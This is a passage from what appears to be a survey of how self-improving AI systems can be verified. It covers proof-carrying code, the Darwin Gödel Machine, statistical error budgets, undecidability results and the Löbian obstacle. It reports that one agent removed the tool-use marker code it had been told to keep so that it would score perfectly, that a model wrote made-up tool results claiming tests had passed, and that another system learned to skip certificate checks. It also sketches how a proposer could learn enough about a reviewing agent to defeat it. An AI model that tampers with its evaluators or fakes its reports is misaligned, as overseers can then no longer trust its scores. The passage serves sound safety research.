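Proof-carrying code avoids most of these difficulties by asking for less. Whoever proposes a program must also supply the proof, and the proof concerns a safety policy, not whether the program is an improvement. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed the method for operating systems. The kernel, the part of an operating system that has full access to memory, sometimes runs small programs on behalf of an application. A typical one is a filter that picks out the network packets the application wants. A faulty or malicious filter could overwrite the kernel's own data, so the kernel handles it in three steps:

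1. The kernel publishes a safety policy. For example, a filter may read only the current packet and may write only to its own scratch memory.
2. The application supplies the filter in machine code, with a formal proof that this code obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof against the code it received and runs the filter only if the proof is valid.

Suppose the kernel guarantees that every packet has at least 64 bytes, numbered from 0, and the filter reads byte 23. The proof that this read is allowed needs little more than 23 < 64. A filter that reads byte 80 would have to test the packet's length first, and its proof would rely on the result of that test. Once the kernel has checked the proof, it can run the filter at full speed, because it doesn't need to monitor each memory access.

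A digital signature would establish only who wrote the filter, and even an honest programmer can write an unsafe one by mistake. A proof also protects against tampering. If someone alters the filter on the way to the kernel, the kernel rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered filter, in which case it is safe too.

The gate on the pump applies proof-carrying code to a program's own successors. But a safety policy, like the pump's limit, permits useless programs, so a self-improving system with this gate still needs a way to decide which safe rewrites are worth adopting. Test scores may be good enough for that, because a wrong choice among safe rewrites reduces performance but doesn't affect the safety guarantee.

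### Test scores and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof requirement entirely. Their Darwin Gödel Machine started with one coding agent, which consisted of a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and some Python code that let it run commands and edit files. The system then created 80 new agents, one at a time, by repeating this loop:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance and a large number of existing children lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
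2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results, propose one new feature and add it to its own code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on 200 in total if it is among the best so far.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

(The numbers of tasks are those for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects.)

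This gate is very permissive, since a new agent doesn't have to beat its parent. Its score affects only how likely it is to be chosen as a parent itself. Accepting lower-scoring agents helps the search. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents. When the researchers made the system always build on its latest version, it did worse, because one bad rewrite made the next improvement harder.

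The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the gains carried over to a different model and a different benchmark. When both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also reached 28.9% on Polyglot, which its search had not used. This is good evidence that the rewrites did more than exploit quirks of one benchmark.

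The scores that guided the search were still too optimistic. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the best agent scored 38.0%, over seven points higher than on the full benchmark. Such a gap is likely when a system tries many agents on a few tasks and keeps the top scorer, because that agent was probably lucky.

In another experiment, the system gamed an evaluation meant to reduce invented tool use. In long sessions, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as plain text, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a fix. They had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool, so they could detect an imitated tool call when a marker appeared in the model's own text. Agents scored up to 2 points, for avoiding detected imitations and for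 actually using their tools.

One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two rewrites by removing the code that added the markers, although it had been told to leave them alone. This left the detector with nothing to find but did not fix the underlying problem. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

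The number of detected markers was a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. Hiding the detector did not protect the score, because the detector relied on markers produced by code the agent could rewrite. For the pump, property K prevented this kind of failure by covering the update routine as well as the control routine. Similarly, a test score is trustworthy only if rewrites cannot alter anything the score depends on.

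Later systems changed how the search works and how much a rewrite may alter. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the combined success of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. Hyperagents learned from a contaminated benchmark to skip security-certificate checks. None of these changes restores the requirement for a proof, and a system that can edit more of itself has more ways to interfere with its evaluation.

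### An error budget for a whole run

A useless rewrite can pass a test by luck, and the chance of accepting at least one grows as more are tested. If 40 useless rewrites each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. In 2021, Jean Feng and colleagues studied a related problem in medical prediction software, where a series of updates can make the software worse even though each update looks no worse than the version before it.

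Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of making any such mistake in the entire run. The k-th rewrite to reach the final test may pass by mistake with probability at most αₖ, and these levels must add up to no more than a total budget δ. One suitable choice is

αₖ = δ/(k(k+1)).

For δ = 0.05, the first three levels are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. Since 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the sum of the levels stays below 0.05 however long the run continues. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of ever accepting a useless rewrite is at most 5%. The tests don't have to be independent, but the system must choose each rewrite before drawing the data used to test it, and must count the levels used on failed attempts toward the 0.05 total.

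The system can run such a test by betting that the new version is better. It starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by 1 + 0.2X after each task, where X is 1 if only the new version solves the task, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. If the new version is no better, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. The system therefore accepts the kth rewrite when its money reaches 1/αₖ units. This threshold is 40 units for the first rewrite but 2,200 for the tenth, so later rewrites need much stronger evidence.

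Wu and colleagues tried this on software that computes integrals numerically, where a rewrite changes how finely the program divides the range. The score was the share of 36 integrals that the program got right to within 0.001. They ran each gate 2,000 times with 40 proposals per run:

| Gate | Runs with at least one mistake | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen on 8 tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
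| Screen, then a 5% test for each rewrite | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a test with a 5% total budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The budget prevented the quick screen's mistakes but used about nine times the resources. Separate 5% tests did just as well with slightly fewer resources than the budget. When the researchers required ten times the accuracy, the quick screen also made no mistakes.

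In simulations with invented effects, the budget made more difference to the error rate. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs with the budget had a mistake, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% of runs with separate tests. But runs with the budget ended with lower scores in all four settings. Nearly all the mistakes they avoided were accepting rewrites that had no effect, and avoiding these meant missing useful rewrites. Where even the strongest improvements were small, runs with the budget accepted about 0.3 useful rewrites each, compared with about 1.3 for runs with separate tests. By the tenth attempt, an improvement of 0.10 had a 4.6% chance of passing the final test. Even the best possible test limited to 512 observations could not have raised this chance above 14.6%.

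They also used the gate on a real learning system, an image classifier that they trained from scratch. The first proposed rewrite was a version trained further at a lower learning rate. Out of 25,000 random comparisons, the new version alone was right in 3,941 and the old one alone in 954, so the gate accepted it. The second proposal started from the accepted version and scored 0.43 points higher on the images used for development. A gate that relied on that score would have accepted it. In the final test, the proposal won 401 comparisons and lost 405, and the gate rejected it. The two versions scored 77.39% and 77.35% on a separate set of images, so the rejection made little difference to accuracy.

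Two decisions are too few to show how the budget performs over a long run. Wu and colleagues also no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements. One of these results, on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, showed an average gain of 2.35 percentage points over 25 paired runs, but a statistical lower bound on the gain was −79.66.

The guarantee covers only a score on a stated distribution of tasks, not safety properties that the score omits. It also holds only if the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget are in a protected layer that no rewrite can change. According to Wu and colleagues, a later framework called SEA combines a similar budget with a more complete agent. SEA's developer leaves open whether the combination stays safe when the system's own updates change the data it encounters.

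Such a system may also be unable to keep improving forever. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a gate with a finite budget accepts only finitely many rewrites. One sufficient condition is that each test uses at most a fixed number of new win-or-lose observations. With 512 observations per test, their bound on the expected number of accepted rewrites is 0.05 × 2⁵¹², which is too large to matter in practice. The result does suggest that permanently limiting the risk of error may conflict with unlimited progress.

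### When risk must stay finite and progress must not

Arsenios Scrivens studies this conflict in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. As before, δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe rewrite proposed at step n. Let aₙ be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞ and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … = ∞.

If the first sum is finite, the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe rewrite. If the second sum is infinite, the expected number of safe rewrites the gate accepts grows without limit. This second condition is weak, since acceptance rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy it.

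The main theorem concerns classifiers, gates that judge a rewrite by some measured features. It assumes that the features of safe and unsafe rewrites overlap, so that any set of feature values that safe rewrites sometimes produce can also come from unsafe ones. Then

aₙ ≤ C · δₙᵝ,

where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. If δₙ = 1/n² and β = 3/4, for instance, aₙ is at most C/n¹·⁵, which has a finite sum. Scrivens shows that both conditions cannot hold whenever δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, with a further technical condition on the overlap.

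The theorem does not cover error rates that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n). With such rates, the best classifier can meet both conditions if the features follow bell curves, as in Scrivens's main example. The calculation for a finite number of steps is more informative.

Suppose the gate scores each rewrite. The scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 for unsafe rewrites and on 1 for safe ones. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the separation is 1. A risk budget of 1 over a million steps allows an error rate of one in a million at each step. The gate must therefore accept only scores above 4.75, which an unsafe rewrite exceeds once in a million times. This threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the center for safe rewrites, so a safe rewrite has a chance of about 0.000087 of exceeding it. Over a million safe proposals, the gate accepts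 about 87.

A budget of 1 is not even very safe. If an unsafe rewrite comes up at every step, the chance of rejecting them all is only about 37%. With a budget of 0.01, the gate would accept about 2 safe rewrites in a million. The result also depends heavily on the separation:

| Separation | Safe rewrites accepted out of a million, with a budget of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,950 |
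| 4 | about 226,000 |

Scrivens reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical control systems. With separations that small, a classifier would be nearly useless over a million steps. A classifier that was very good at separating safe from unsafe rewrites could accept a substantial share of the good ones.

### What the verifier needs

Scrivens contrasts the 87 rewrites with 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts only what it can prove safe. The 500,000 figure is based on the assumption that the verifier accepts half of all safe rewrites and no unsafe ones, not on a measurement.

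The verifier starts from a version that is known to be safe by a margin m. For a robot, m could be the smallest distance it keeps from any obstacle in a list of scenarios. Let L be a number such that changing the parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. The verifier accepts every version whose parameters lie within r = m/L of the starting version. If the robot keeps at least 2 meters away from obstacles and L is 4, then r is 0.5, and any version within that distance stays clear of the obstacles. The guarantee holds only for the listed scenarios.

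Since the ball doesn't move, 500,000 accepted rewrites would all be small variations on the same starting version. To go further, someone has to verify a new center. The acceptance rate also depends on the size of the proposed changes, because a system that suggests only tiny ones can get nearly all of them accepted. For language models, the provable values of L allow very little change. Scrivens calculates that about 3.5 training steps fit inside the ball for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about 2.3 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

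The experiment on GPT-2 used an estimated L instead. Scrivens allowed changes to 147,456 adapter parameters, a small addition to the model's 124 million. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the value after the initial training. All 50 altered versions tested inside the ball were safe, and the acceptance rate for safe rewrites was 0.352. Fifty successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, so the claim of zero false acceptances depends on L being correct. Scrivens estimated L by trying 100 random directions and multiplying by a safety factor of five, and therefore calls the result conditional. For systems of up to 17,408 parameters, a mathematically derived bound makes the guarantee unconditional.

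Scrivens capped the radius in this experiment at 2.53, half the length of the adapter's parameter vector, although the formula gives about 97 (the margin of 16.31 divided by the estimated L of 0.168). Outside the ball with the capped radius, 8 of 100 altered versions were unsafe, all of them more than 1.5 times that radius from its center. If any of these lay within 97 of the center, the estimated L was too low. The experiment is therefore better evidence that small changes to GPT-2 do little harm than that the method can find the boundary of what is safe.

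The theorem that defeats classifiers does not apply to the verifier, even though the verifier is also a simple rule that accepts some parameters and rejects others. The theorem's overlap assumption fails inside the ball, where safe rewrites occur and unsafe ones do not. Suppose a rewrite is a single number x and is unsafe if x is above 1 or below −1. A gate that measures x exactly can accept everything from −1 to 1 without error, but a gate whose measurements can be off by any amount runs some risk with every reading it accepts. A learned classifier that happened to accept exactly the versions in the ball would be just as safe as the verifier, although nobody would know this without a proof.

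Scrivens's results support verification only where someone can certify a region that contains no unsafe rewrites. Proof-carrying code provides such a region in another way. If the checker works correctly and the policy is the right one, no program with a valid proof violates it. This region can have any shape and may include programs that differ greatly from the original, so it is more promising for code than a ball around one version. Neither theorem indicates how many useful rewrites a certified region will contain.

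## Why no automatic check can accept every good rewrite and no bad one

A gate that accepts only what it can prove safe may reject many good rewrites. An ideal gate would be sound and complete, meaning it would accept every rewrite that has the required property and no others. No program that always finishes with an answer can do this for programs in general. The mathematics behind this result dates from the 1930s to the 1950s.

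### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as never returning more than 10. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no program can take an arbitrary program as input and always determine correctly whether it has the property.

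The pump shows why. Let W be any program at all, and suppose someone proposes this control routine:

```
control(request):
    run W
    return 50
```

If W eventually stops, the routine returns 50 and breaks the limit of 10; otherwise it never returns anything, so it keeps the limit. A gate that could always determine whether a control routine keeps the limit could therefore determine whether any program W eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every W. Even a short W can be hard to judge. Suppose W searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Deciding whether the pump is safe then means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

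Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle trace every state they can reach. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that the checking computer would have to be far larger than the one it checks. A machine with a million bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and they suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists similar results for systems that always stop. For example, verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. He adds that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

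### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

For any gate, we can construct a rewrite that the gate gets wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem* does this with a simple score, J(p), which is 1 if the program p stops and returns 1 when run on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A rewrite from p to q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p), so the only possible improvement is from 0 to 1. The gate, V, receives the texts of p and q and always stops with "accept" or "reject".

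Let p be a program that just returns 0, so J(p) = 0. The candidate is

```
q(input):
    if V(p, q) accepts:
        return 0
    return 1
```

There are two possibilities:

- V accepts q. Then q returns 0, so J(q) = 0 and q is not an improvement. V has accepted a bad rewrite, so it is not sound.
- V rejects q. Then q returns 1, so J(q) = 1 and q is an improvement. V has rejected a good rewrite, so it is not complete.

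The proof needs a program that can run V on its own text, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that one exists. Let f be a procedure that takes the text of any program e and writes a new program, f(e), which runs V(p, e) and then returns 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. To write f(e), the procedure only has to insert the text of e into a template. Kleene's theorem states that for any such procedure there is a program q that behaves exactly as f(q) does, so q returns 0 if V(p, q) accepts and 1 if it rejects, as the proof requires.

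The assumption that V always stops is needed only to ensure that q stops. If V ran forever on q, q would also run forever and score 0, and V would have made no mistake, since it never accepted q. A gate without a deadline can avoid the mistake this way, but the system might wait forever for a decision.

The same construction works for any score that depends only on behavior and can take at least two values. It also works for the pump's limit. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then returns min(request, 10) if the gate rejects it and the full request if the gate accepts it.

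The paper acknowledges that these techniques are old, and that for a fixed p its first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. It provides machine-checked proofs of its three main theorems. Its main addition is to connect these techniques to systems that game their evaluators, since q is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. To build something like q, a proposer needs information about the gate. An AI agent that proposes changes could get this by asking the reviewing agent whether it would accept a change, by learning from past decisions, or by reading the reviewer's comments. The agent's predictions might be wrong, so unlike q it would not be certain to defeat the gate, but it could still succeed often enough to matter.

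### Searching, randomness and secrecy

A system doesn't need to judge every rewrite correctly if it can find a good one. So suppose we replace the gate with a searcher, which receives the current version p and the code of a program that generates proposals. It must return an improvement if the proposals include one, and otherwise report that there are none.

This is impossible too. Suppose the generator proposes q first and then p itself, over and over. This time q runs the searcher on p and the generator, returns 0 if the searcher chooses q, and returns 1 otherwise. If the searcher chooses q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the searcher reports that there are no improvements, q scores 1, so the searcher has missed an improvement. If the searcher chooses p, it has chosen a program no better than the current one.

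Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the gate flips coins and only has to be right with a probability of at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. Because it always stops, however the coins fall, it can use only a limited number of flips on a given pair. An ordinary program could run the gate on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. With three flips there are eight sequences, and if the gate accepts in six of them, the right answer must be "accept". This program would always be right, making it the perfect gate that cannot exist, so the randomized gate cannot exist either.

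Hiding the gate's code is more useful in practice, because a proposer that doesn't have the code can't deliberately build q. But this bad candidate still exists, so a guarantee that covers every possible rewrite is false. The protection also weakens as the proposer learns which proposals the gate accepts and rejects. A gate that changes after each decision has the same problem, because in each state it is an ordinary gate with its own bad candidate.

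These theorems concern only programs, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. *The Self-Improvement Problem* treats this limit as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. The limit is not evidence that people judge rewrites accurately.

### What a gate that demands proofs will miss

A gate that requires a valid proof, like the Gödel machine's, accepts no bad rewrites as long as its proof system proves only true statements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

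Suppose that every pump control routine that keeps the limit had a proof that the gate would accept. Then we could find out whether any given program W stops. We would build a routine that runs W and then returns 50. We would run W while searching through all possible proofs, shortest first, for one that the routine keeps the limit. If W stops, we will see it stop. If W never stops, the routine never returns 50, so it keeps the limit and we will eventually find the proof. Either way we get an answer, which contradicts Turing's result.

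So some safe routines have no proof. There must be infinitely many, because if there were finitely many, we could list them as exceptions and the procedure would work again. With the paper's own score, it may be true but unprovable that the old version p never returns 1.

This result doesn't show how much a system would lose by demanding proofs, because nobody would want to install the unprovable routines used in the argument. Each one runs an arbitrary program and then does something forbidden. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* concludes that such limits constrain recursive self-improvement but don't rule it out.

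### Limits on time and on the number of proposals

A perfect check is possible if the score itself includes a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p, run on the input 0, returns 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the searcher considers at most B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps for generating each. It can then run every proposal and return the first that scores higher than the current version. It never returns a bad proposal, and it finds a good one if there is one within these limits. With 100 proposals, and limits of a million steps for generating each and a million for running it, the search takes at most 201 million steps, including a million to score the current version.

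The self-referential candidate q fails here because it runs out of time. To score q, the searcher has to run it, and q in turn runs the searcher. If q finished within T steps, the searcher's run inside q would be shorter than q's whole run. But the searcher's run includes a complete run of q, so it cannot be shorter. Therefore q does not finish within T steps, its bounded score is 0, and the searcher correctly passes over it.

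Without the time limit, q would eventually get the result and return 1, so q is still an improvement by the original score, J, and the searcher is perfect only with respect to J_T.

The result extends to agents that interact with an environment if we also assume a fixed number of interactions, finitely many possible actions and observations, a time limit on each action, and known probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. The fractions matter because no program can always tell whether two arbitrary real numbers are equal, even if it can compute both to any accuracy. A gate can avoid this problem by accepting only improvements larger than some margin. Even under these assumptions, the search may be too large to finish. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ different histories to evaluate.

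### How the true score can fall while the proxy rises

A time-limited score is a proxy, and a long series of correct decisions about a proxy can make a system worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves this with a construction that works for any even number of tasks. In this construction, the true score counts the tasks a version eventually gets right, and the proxy counts only those it gets right within the time limit.

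Version 0 gets all six tasks right but takes slightly too long on each. Every rewrite makes one of the slow tasks fast and makes the program give a wrong answer on another:

| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the proxy accepts all three rewrites, even though each one lowers the true score. This happens without any candidate running the gate on itself or anyone attempting deception. The gate does not detect the loss because a slow right answer and a wrong answer both add 0 to the proxy.

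The paper recommends a short time limit for routine decisions and an occasional repeat of the evaluation with a longer one. If the longer limit covers the slow answers, the scores become 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the decline is obvious. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the longer limit still misses answers that take even more time. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations.

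### The claim that only unchanging systems can be certified

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues for the much stronger conclusion that people can certify a system as permanently safe only once it has stopped changing what it computes. He calls such a system "narrow" and uses "general" only for systems that can compute anything computable and modify themselves without restriction.

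He represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its successor. He proves that if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and some further technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because whether the rule preserves a program's status is a fact about the program's behavior, true of some programs and false of others.

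The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about unchanging systems doesn't follow from it. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, whereas a self-improving system starts from one particular program, and there may be a proof for that one. The pump provides a counterexample. Call a control routine safe if it answers every request and never returns more than 10. Let c be the current version's answer to a request for 10, and let the rule be:

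- if c is 0, the next version returns 50 for every request;
- otherwise, the next version returns the request or (c + 10)/2, whichever is smaller.

The first version returns the request or 5, whichever is smaller. Each later version replaces the cap with the average of the previous cap and 10, which gives 7.5, 8.75, 9.375 and so on. If a cap is below 10, so is the next one, so by induction every version is safe. No two versions compute the same function, so the system never stops changing.

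This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it would turn the safe routine that always returns 0 into one that always returns 50. No algorithm can decide, for every possible control routine, whether the rule would keep it safe, but a one-sentence proof shows that it does for this series of versions.

Gumbau Mezquita partly concedes this. He notes that his theorem "simply does not apply" if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though this restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement somewhat. He also says that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question. The important distinction is therefore between unrestricted and restricted changes, and a system with restricted changes can keep changing forever. How capable it could become is a separate question, which he settles only by how he defines "general".

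He argues that verifiers need verifying because a supervisor must be able to represent everything a general system might do in order to check it. The supervisor must therefore be a general system itself, and nobody can certify that it will remain reliable as it changes. Adding another supervisor to check the first leaves the new one uncertified, and the same is true of the last supervisor in any finite series. A weaker supervisor avoids this problem, but some rewrite will misbehave only in situations that the supervisor doesn't observe.

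This is a reasonable warning about proposals to have one AI system oversee another, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which only checks the proof it is given and doesn't have to predict what the system will do. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The theorem about towers also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a checker can stay unchanged. The regress then ends at a program short enough for people to read, although they still have to trust the specification and the machine that runs the checker.

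Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that only observe a system's behavior on finitely many inputs. Any such verifier will pass a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a real weakness of tests, but he wrongly extends the point to every verifier that finishes in finite time. A verifier can also read the program and check a proof about it.

### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

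Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark and others reply to the impossibility results that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because people can design systems that can be verified. The argument became prominent in 2021, after Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

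Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs, so guaranteeing its safety would require guaranteeing that those programs were safe too. CSER answers that engineers could build the system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that solving useful problems doesn't require running them. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also challenges the mathematics, finding that Rice's theorem does not apply in general to traits such as being contained or moral.

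A system may even be able to run arbitrary programs safely. Melo and colleagues accept that no method can verify every AI system, and propose building systems from parts with proven properties. Their simplest example is a filter in which a "judge" function checks each output, and the system returns a harmless default if the output fails. The combined system's output then always passes the check, whatever the model inside does, provided that the model always stops, which a time limit can ensure.

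For the pump, the filter is the expression min(q(request), 10), where q can be any program, including one that a self-improving system has rewritten a thousand times. If q keeps the limit but has no proof that it does, the filtered version gives exactly the same answers as q, and proving that it keeps the limit is trivial. A gate that demands proofs of this particular property therefore rejects infinitely many safe programs but doesn't exclude any safe behavior, which makes those rejections look less serious.

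This works so well because one comparison is enough to judge an output. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. They also point out that a judge of single outputs may not be enough for an agent that acts repeatedly. For example, a pump limited to 10 liters a minute can obey that limit all day and still deliver 14,400 liters, enough to overflow a 5,000-liter tank. A judge of single outputs also can't enforce secrecy, which depends on more than single outputs. A guarantee that a program stops makes its other properties decidable in principle, but doesn't make them true or quick to check.

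Under this reply, the check is therefore incomplete, because a system designed for verification must reject even good rewrites if they fall outside the design or come without a proof. CSER adds that complex programs can still have unintended consequences even when computability theory does not rule out predicting them. Großmann, who is much more pessimistic about guarantees, agrees that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much useful work a system can do under such restrictions, which the theorems do not settle.

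Tegmark and Omohundro would restrict powerful hardware to running only proof-carrying code. AI systems may write the code and its proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they call "far too messy" to verify easily. They hope that AI tools will extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code. They acknowledge that a system may need human-level general intelligence to extract its own knowledge this way, and propose having a separate AI system analyze the network. Until such a method works, their reply applies to systems that people could build, but not to the neural networks behind today's most capable AI.

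## Whether a system can trust the proofs of its successor

A gate more permissive than property K would let the pump replace its update routine if someone proves that the new version and everything it later installs will keep to 10 liters a minute. The new version will decide what to install by checking further proofs, so the original proof must show that the safety conclusions of those later proofs are true. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb rule out the most obvious form of such a proof.

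### What Gödel and Löb proved

Let T be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a checker can confirm. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ, and □φ is the statement, in T's own language, that a T-proof of φ exists. T can express this because a proof is a finite text, which a number can encode.

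A system is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, covers every system with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic:

if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

In words, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Löb generalized this in 1955:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1. People who rely on T believe these implications for every φ, since otherwise they would have no reason to rely on it, but T cannot prove them all.

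The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then φ". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can run a gate on its own text. Suppose T ⊢ (□φ → φ). Then T can prove each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because line 1 turns any proof of L into a proof of "□L → φ".
3. □L → □□L, because T can check a proof of L and so prove that one exists.
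4. □L → □φ, because a proof of "□L → φ" and a proof of "□L" combine into a proof of φ.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because line 5 is what L states.
7. □L, because lines 1 to 6 are a proof of L.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists the four conditions behind this argument. The system must allow self-referential sentences like L, and it must be able to chain proofs together. When it proves a statement, it must also be able to prove that the statement is provable, and it must be able to use this fact about itself in its own reasoning. Any ordinary system for proving things about programs meets all four conditions.

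### The obstacle, step by step

Let Safe(w) mean that once the pump runs version w, it never exceeds 10 liters a minute, under w or any later version. The current version installs w only if it receives a T-proof of Safe(w). Now suppose someone proposes a successor, q, with the same control routine, a faster way of finding improvements, and the same rule for installing them. The proof of Safe(q) should go like this:

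1. The control routine in q never returns more than 10. This follows from its code.
2. If q installs w, it has checked a T-proof of Safe(w), so □Safe(w) holds. This also follows from the code.
3. If □Safe(w), then Safe(w).
4. So q keeps the limit, and so does everything it installs, which means Safe(q).

T cannot prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, T proves "□Safe(w) → Safe(w)" only if it already proves Safe(w). If T proved this implication for every w, it would also prove that every program is safe, including one that always returns 50, and T would be inconsistent. The pump therefore has to reject q, and it would have to reject even an exact copy of itself for the same reason.

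Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for a more general agent. Theirs has a default action for every situation and a component, the suggester, that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester may propose a different action, with a T-proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. People who believe T's theorems can see that this agent never does worse than its default. The agent cannot repeat their argument about a successor with the same design. (A Gödel machine is in the same position when a rewrite would keep a proof searcher.)

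The current version could avoid step 3 by proving Safe(w) in advance for each version that q might install, but if it could predict all of q's choices, q would hardly be an improvement on it. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they could justifiably conclude that it was playing to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. Vingean reflection is this kind of abstract reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one cannot predict. In a proof, statements about the successor's actions must therefore begin "for every action the successor takes". *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how an agent could reason reliably in this way about its future versions.

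### An agent that never presses the button

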